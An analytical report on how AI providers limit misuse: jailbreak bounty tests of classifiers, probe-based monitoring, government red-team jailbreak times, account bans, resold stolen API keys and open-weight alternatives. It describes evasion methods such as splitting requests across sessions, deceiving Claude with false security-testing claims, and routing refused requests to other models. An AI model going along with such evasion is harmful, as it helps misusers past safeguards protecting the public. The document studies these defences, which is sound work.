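Such errors are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

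In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should always block the first, which includes writing ransomware and evading security software. They also block the second, which includes penetration testing (authorized break-ins to find weaknesses), until the company can better limit such work to people it trusts. They allow many requests in the third, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction as part of the margin. Requests in the fourth, which includes debugging and secure coding, should get through, but some are blocked.

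### The prototype and the public challenge

Before settling on that system, Anthropic tested a much stricter prototype. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to report flaws), it invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 took an active part over two months. Each could earn up to $15,000 for using a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions.

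A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of points that a model without safeguards would typically include. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none answered more than five at full detail. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

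The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refused everything would have done even better in the test, so the result showed that a classifier could withstand prolonged attack, but not that it could stay useful while doing so.

Partial protection may still matter because a weapon takes many steps to build. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the necessary detail for each, roughly the success rate of the best participant. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to suggest that their safeguards could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. They call the calculation illustrative, and it is probably too optimistic, because a jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next and a determined person can fill some gaps from textbooks.

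In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

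Attackers put similar effort into both tests, even though the prototype lasted two months and the system in the public challenge lasted five days. The challenge attracted 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it in one week. If attackers found a universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, a test with as many hours as the prototype's would find none about 28% of the time. The two results therefore don't show that the prototype was much harder to break, although its refusal rate suggests that it should have been.

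### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next design. Further tests of the first design had produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Part of the problem was that one classifier saw only the question and the other only the answer, so each half of a harmful exchange could look harmless on its own. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

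Some jailbreaks get past a classifier but leave the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who doesn't know the subject may not notice that the answers have become unreliable. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

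The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, so the team put a lighter check in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. Because the first check never blocks anything itself, frequent false alarms are acceptable.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which turns the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes an answer into an estimate of harm:

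*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of numbers describing the model's internal activity at one token, *w* is a set of weights learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the team averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word isn't enough to flag an answer.

The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a month of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the full classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the full classifier 45%. The combination outperformed either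 one alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (previous system = 100) |
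|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final safeguard adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model, so the company can afford to check every exchange. It also advertises an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the figure from 2025. The previous system in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a drop of just under a third. Both intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one.

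The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the final system were no better than the two-stage one, testers would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, there would be less than a 5% chance of a gap that large in favor of the newer systems. But the attempts may not have been equally likely to succeed, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

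Anthropic also reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of testing, but this holds only under the stricter standard that a universal jailbreak must answer all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions, and the single serious vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight.

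The test was also short for such a rare event. If testers found a jailbreak that met the stricter standard every 580 hours on average, a test of this length would still find none about 5% of the time. No one found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system during the bounty program either, but experts working outside the program later found several with substantial effort and automated tools.

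### How long the government's experts take

Anthropic designed and graded most of these tests itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked models from several companies, so it can compare them. By late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so defenders can't count on a jailbreak making a model's answers much less accurate.

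The time it needed varied greatly. The table combines its published figures with figures for particular comparisons from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of the institute's red team.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
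| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute's often-repeated claim of a 40-fold increase in expert effort comes from the first row, which compares two different tasks. The tester used an already public attack on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. Much of the increase is therefore the difference between looking up a method and discovering one. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked the method. The increase is still real progress, since the public attack no longer worked, but it concerns only two models, and Davies himself called expert time a rough measure.

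The other rows suggest that safeguards are strong where companies have chosen to make them strong. A classifier trained to recognize biological weapons doesn't stop fraud, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Some harmful requests got answers without any jailbreak. A misuser who doesn't care which kind of harm they cause can therefore switch from a safeguard that takes five hours to get past to one that takes ten minutes, using the same model.

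In data from a public competition, the institute found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attempts to trick them. Differences in general ability, measured by a science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to misuse if the classifier guarding it is too weak to follow what the model is doing. Companies therefore can't expect safeguards to improve automatically with each new model.

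In its 2026 cybersecurity testing, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks that the model carries out on its own. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

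Six hours is far more than the ten minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology, which suggests that at least one company has extended its stronger defenses to cybersecurity. But it is no more than the best figure for biology a year earlier. Defenders could have stopped improving, or they could have improved about as fast as their testers. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated search could also produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

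OpenAI put far more effort into its next model, GPT-5.6. It searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 years of work for one chip. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

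### Repairing a broken safeguard

Given that expectation, the central question about repair is whether fixing one jailbreak also blocks similar ones. If every variation needs its own fix, attackers can stay ahead with small changes. But if one fix blocks a whole family of attacks, each discovery creates more work for attackers than for the developer.

*Rapid Response* (2024) gives some grounds for optimism. It tested a method in which developers watch for new jailbreaks, use a model to generate many variations on the few they have seen, and retrain a filter on the results. The filter became much better at blocking both the attacks it had trained on and unfamiliar ones, and the number of harmless requests it wrongly blocked rose only modestly. The generated variations were important for blocking the unfamiliar attacks.

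The experience with GPT-5.6 suggests the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. A retrained filter can stop people who copy or slightly alter a known attack, who are probably most of the people who would use one. It has less effect on a specialist who can find a different method in a day. Retraining may therefore protect well against the spread of a known jailbreak even when it does little to prevent people from finding new ones.

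Claude Fable 5 is an example of a repair with known dates. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls that day, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. On June 30 Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, and access returned the next day.

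The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order. No outsider could use the bypass in the meantime, but only because the model was unavailable. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors, which affected customers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

Anthropic said the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government had at first treated the matter as much more serious. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone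 can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores.

A jailbreak can therefore become less serious without anyone fixing it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw. It would have been dangerous in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. The safeguard has also lost its value, since it now blocks something anyone can get elsewhere.

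Developers can only fix jailbreaks they know about, so they try to make reporting attractive. Anthropic opened a bounty program for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the summer of 2026. Its earlier programs paid little for testers' time. The $95,000 it paid for attacks on the prototype was about $20 per hour of testing, and the public challenge cost about $15 an hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that people with stronger incentives might find stronger attacks. A criminal who could use a cybersecurity jailbreak to break into companies would have such an incentive. The median ransom among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000, more than the prototype program's entire payout.

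Bounties and government testing both depend on disclosure. In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards. AI companies have a large advantage over software makers because they run their models on their own servers and can update a classifier for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install a fix. But retraining a classifier only makes a certain kind of attack less likely to work, while a fix to a program can remove a flaw completely.

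### Hours in a test and days in the world

None of these test results directly shows how long a safeguard will last after release. Participants in the public challenge spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours to produce a universal jailbreak, an average of about 11 hours each. In Anthropic's later tests of the same design, people who found universal jailbreaks needed an average of 27 hours. Unlike the 3,700-hour total, that average excludes the time spent by people who failed.

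If a skilled person needs 27 hours to find a jailbreak, one such person could break the safeguard within a week of its release. But the safeguard might last for years if few people have the skill and none of them is interested in misuse. How long it lasts depends on how many capable people try, how much time they have, and whether they share what they find. Red-teaming exercises don't measure any of these.

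Test conditions favor the attacker in some ways. In the public challenge, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to build a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In normal operation, it could have retrained them as soon as it noticed a successful attack.

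In other ways the tests overstate the safeguard's strength. They end after a few weeks, while a popular model may stay in service for a year or more. Participants who succeed tell the developer, which a misuser wouldn't do. AISI's times come from specialists, and it expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. But a novice could skip that work by obtaining a specialist's method.

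Testers can also fail as often as they like. In the test of Anthropic's final system, they made about 114 attempts an hour on average. At that pace, the participant who took 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability would have made about 3,400 attempts. On an ordinary account, many of those would have set off the classifiers, and Anthropic could have closed the account long before then.

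## Usage monitoring, account bans and restricted access

Before a provider can ban an account, it has to notice the account, work out what the user is doing and decide whether that breaks its rules. The user can get a lot done in the meantime and can try to return after the ban. A ban's effect therefore depends on how quickly the provider detects misuse and how long the banned user stays away.

### From a flagged request to a ban

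An investigation can start with one request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research (altering an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties) on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated and found that it came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models.

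A single flag is weak evidence when misuse is rare, so investigators then check the account's history to see how heavily the customer uses it, from where, and whether the same instructions recur. In some propaganda operations, users gave Claude nearly identical instructions in hundreds of sessions.

Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and two linked Iranian surveillance units used 16. Finding these links matters most when each account does too little to attract attention. The clearest examples come from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude through false accounts.

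| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in one day | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

The last column assumes that the companies spread their requests evenly. An account that makes 850 requests a day stands out, but many ordinary customers make six or 13. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one.

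People have to make the harder judgments. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Technical skill is also a weak guide to which users are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of AI-assisted attacks to a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. Their results cast doubt on the assumption that attackers who use more techniques or more sophisticated ones pose a greater risk, which makes sense if AI can supply the techniques to anyone.

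A ban usually covers every account that investigators can link to the misuser. Anthropic then often builds automated checks for the same methods, in case the misuser opens new accounts. When OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations to try to keep the operation from returning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

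Companies also share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, that help identify an operation. OpenAI once told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic followed up and found and removed an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

Monitoring is most useful against misuse that looks harmless in any single message. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. No single exchange revealed the deception or the charges, so a classifier checking each message separately would have detected only flirtation.

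A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was mundane, but together they amounted to a scheme for getting European goods to Russian military customers despite export controls.

Investigators can also use evidence of AI use to find related activity that involves no AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert institute with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

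In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more influence campaigns. An Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines, and a Russian group had run a fake think tank aimed at Latin America. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

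Those reports were very useful to investigators because they described the campaign from the inside. But they also show that a ban may do little to limit what a group can do. If this group wrote its propaganda by other means, losing access to ChatGPT mostly deprived it of some help with paperwork.

A provider can see only the requests that pass through its own servers, and sometimes it doesn't keep those for later review. Some services operate under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the content of requests. The platform behind the chikungunya application sent its scientists' requests through such a service. Anthropic's rule of keeping traffic on its most capable models for 30 days should narrow this gap, but only for those models.

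A ban also can't undo finished work. One consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local computers with a local AI model, so the ban cut off Claude's engineering help but didn't stop the surveillance. The dating apps needed Claude for every conversation. Slow detection therefore does much more harm when someone misuses the model to build something that can run without it than when they need the model every day.

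### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case of theft-only extortion in which the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) dates the operation to July 2025 and quotes Anthropic as saying that some demands exceeded $500,000. The Japan Times (2025) gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000.

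If all 17 attacks happened in July, the extortionist hit a new organization about every two days, and detection a week earlier might have spared three or four victims. The ban stopped further attacks with those accounts, but it didn't recover the data already stolen, and Anthropic could no longer see what the extortionist did with that data.

Two months later Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work without human help.

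The operators lied about their purpose, convincing Claude that they were a security company running defensive tests. In cybersecurity, a model may help or refuse depending on the user's stated purpose. Refusal training did not stop the operators, and monitoring caught them only after the attacks had begun. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. An early ban stops one account but also warns the people behind it, who may have others that investigators have not found yet.

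Catching this group did not stop its method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, had adopted the same method.

### What banned users do next

Some banned users come back almost at once. When Anthropic finished investigating the chikungunya platform in May 2026, it banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays that hid where the traffic came from. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks they were developing the platform on ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. If a ban counts as a repair, its break time (the time until the next working way around it) was a matter of days.

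Alibaba had at least two pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. One case can't establish how long attackers take on average to regain access after a ban, but preparation shortens that time.

A misuser who comes back gives investigators a second look at what they are doing. After the chikungunya platform returned, Anthropic learned that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. It also saw that the operator had changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

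Dividing work this way means each company sees only part of it. The competitor sees a biology question without the history that made Anthropic suspicious, and Anthropic no longer sees the question. Sharing indicators helps only after one company has noticed something.

Misusers also divide work within one service. An Iranian malware developer made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent in later sessions, when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets also split its work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group still got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude within hours to explain the failure.

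Monitoring should have an advantage here, because a reviewer can put the pieces back together, but this may not happen in time. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic banned the accounts only after the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

Other misusers give up on the protected model. Zhipu, which Anthropic also accuses of distillation, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities but eventually stopped because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

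Opus 4.6 is also Anthropic's model, so users can sometimes avoid a safeguard without switching providers. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with models in Anthropic's weakest class. The company's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The classifiers therefore still limited the help the researcher got, even though the researcher found a way to continue. Anthropic could retire its older models sooner or extend its stricter safeguards to them, though extending the safeguards would cause more requests to be wrongly refused.

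### Stolen keys and resold access

Misusers can steal access to someone else's account instead of opening their own. Companies that build software on an AI model connect to it with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. According to Anthropic, a thief benefits because the key can be resold, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the victim's.

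A key stolen from an established company weakens monitoring where it is usually strongest, because the company has a long, innocent history and the thief's requests are mixed with its normal traffic. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

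Stolen keys also need a different fix, because banning the account would punish the victim. The owner has to replace the key instead, and a thief with more keys can switch to another. In all the cases Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from its customers, not from its own systems.

Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who also open accounts under false identities and sell access to people who can't or won't buy it openly. One such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anyone reviewing such an account sees many customers' work mixed together, which makes one customer's intentions hard to follow.

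Reselling can let a provider cut off many users with one ban, much as a takedown cuts off a ransomware group's affiliates. Buyers also can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that secretly used a different model, and it stole its customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. If such fraud is common, it may deter some misusers more than the provider's own rules do.

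Resold access also contributes to a wider rise in attacks. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks that AI agents had carried out since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed the falling cost of attacks largely on freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

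How much better monitoring could help depends on whether attackers use resellers or open-weight models more. Requests sent through a reseller still reach the provider's servers, where monitoring could stop them, but no provider can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. The agency also described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, and said that basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. The targeted organizations can therefore catch some of what AI providers miss.

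Providers can also sue the sellers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using keys stolen from customers to access its AI service and of selling that access with software for evading its safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can disrupt a business that would survive losing individual accounts. But it takes months, while resellers can replace keys much faster, and a judgment is hard to enforce against people in other countries.

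### The misusers nobody counts

Almost everything known about misuse after release comes from providers' accounts of the people they caught. Anthropic calls its cases "the most notable and novel" it identified, so they can't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company detects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses and because reports of successful bans reflect well on its safeguards.

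Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. This is limited evidence that their safeguards work, because the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, when Fable was publicly available for only about nine weeks and Mythos was never generally available. Zhipu's retreat is better evidence for Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic saw someone try and give up.

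Threat reports also seldom give the length of time that misuse lasted before detection, but their dates sometimes set an upper limit. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced the disruption on September 30, 2026, and traced the campaign back to the first week of July. Detection therefore took at most 13 weeks from the earliest activity OpenAI found, and may have taken much less.

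Returns after a ban are even harder to measure. A banned user who comes back with a convincing new identity looks like a new customer, so providers mainly learn about the returns that fail, and the number of known cases is only a minimum.

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and their method could help here. Suppose two companies each keep a list of the misusers they have caught. If the first list has *a* names, the second has *b*, and *m* names appear on both, the estimated number of misusers active on both services is

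*N* = *ab* / *m*

If one company caught 40 such misusers, the other caught 30, and ten were on both lists, the estimate would be 120. Together the companies would have caught 60 different people and missed another 60. The method assumes that being caught by one company doesn't change the chance of being caught by the other. Tips like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic break that assumption by putting more people on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The companies would have to compare what each had found before sharing any tips. Even then the estimate would leave out people who use only one service, and it would be too low if some misusers are hard for either company to catch.

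### Checking users before they get access

Monitoring finds misusers late and misses an unknown number of them, so a provider may prefer to check people before giving them access to its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5.2, only to approved organizations.

The best argument for limiting access to trusted users comes from cases in which classifiers worked as designed but could not determine the user's intent. Two researchers used Claude to design and modify toxins in research programs with mostly medical aims, such as developing new painkillers. The classifier allowed nearly all of this work because it was built to keep novices from making known weapons, and the researchers were studying new compounds. The same compounds could become medicines or poisons, and no one can reliably tell from a technical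 question which the user wants. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

But it is hard to tell from credentials whether someone can be trusted. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such scientists could pass an interview about their intentions without lying. A provider would have to examine the institution, its funding and the project as well as the applicant. That is slow, and it is hardest to do in the secretive countries where it matters most.

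Verified access also gives attackers a reason to target the people who have it. A key stolen from an ordinary customer mostly saves the thief money and hides their identity, but one stolen from an approved organization could unlock abilities the thief can't buy. One Russian-speaking group has already tried something similar. After extorting companies in hotel booking and finance, it stole working keys from a company that sells AI services, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

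The failure is encouraging, though a group that succeeded quietly might not appear in a threat report. Identity checks alone are unlikely to stop attackers of this kind. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But the same group was already mass-producing verified accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces that also checked identity.

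Monitoring should work better within a small group of approved users. The provider knows what each organization does, so a hospital laboratory that starts probing corporate networks would stand out, and the provider can call and ask why. An attacker would have to get into an approved user's account and then imitate that user's normal work. Most attackers won't bother if a weaker or less guarded model is good enough.

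## Switching to models without safeguards

The least guarded capable models are open-weight ones, which users can run on their own machines, where a provider's classifiers and investigators can't reach them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this loss of control is permanent, since anyone can copy the weights and pass them on. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone when the US government objected to it in June 2026, but the developer of an open-weight model has no way to do this.

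Users can also remove a model's refusals, but with recent models they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI also found that they may be harder to jailbreak than those of other Chinese models.

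Z.ai, called Zhipu in the previous section, took more care with its next model. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 was trained to reject malicious tasks and came with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was weak. In simulated tests, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other groups' tests of GLM-5.2 make the result easy to believe.

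### Measuring the open-weight lag

Someone misusing AI who switches to an open-weight model usually gives up some capability. Researchers commonly measure this loss by the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. They give both kinds of model the same tests and look up when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

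In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months. The estimate comes partly from 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginners' exercises to problems that usually need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models carry out simulated attacks on company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this one, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

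Small differences in how reliably a model completes each step have a large effect over a long attack. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its attacks, but one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish only about 19%. This may be why the lag is longer in the simulated network, although AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

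AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the new range describes only the better of the two open models AISI tested. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did not get as far in the simulated attack as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months.

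The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits, into a single index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on this index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the best closed models in October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

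*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a much shorter figure, based on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures differ partly because the researchers stop counting at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the count grows by a day for every day after that. Lee and Barry counted up to their analysis in mid-October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, four to five months after GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI had stopped counting at the release, its figure would have been well within AISI's range. The table uses the lag at release for every model because that is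 how long a misuser has to wait for an open model of a given ability.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
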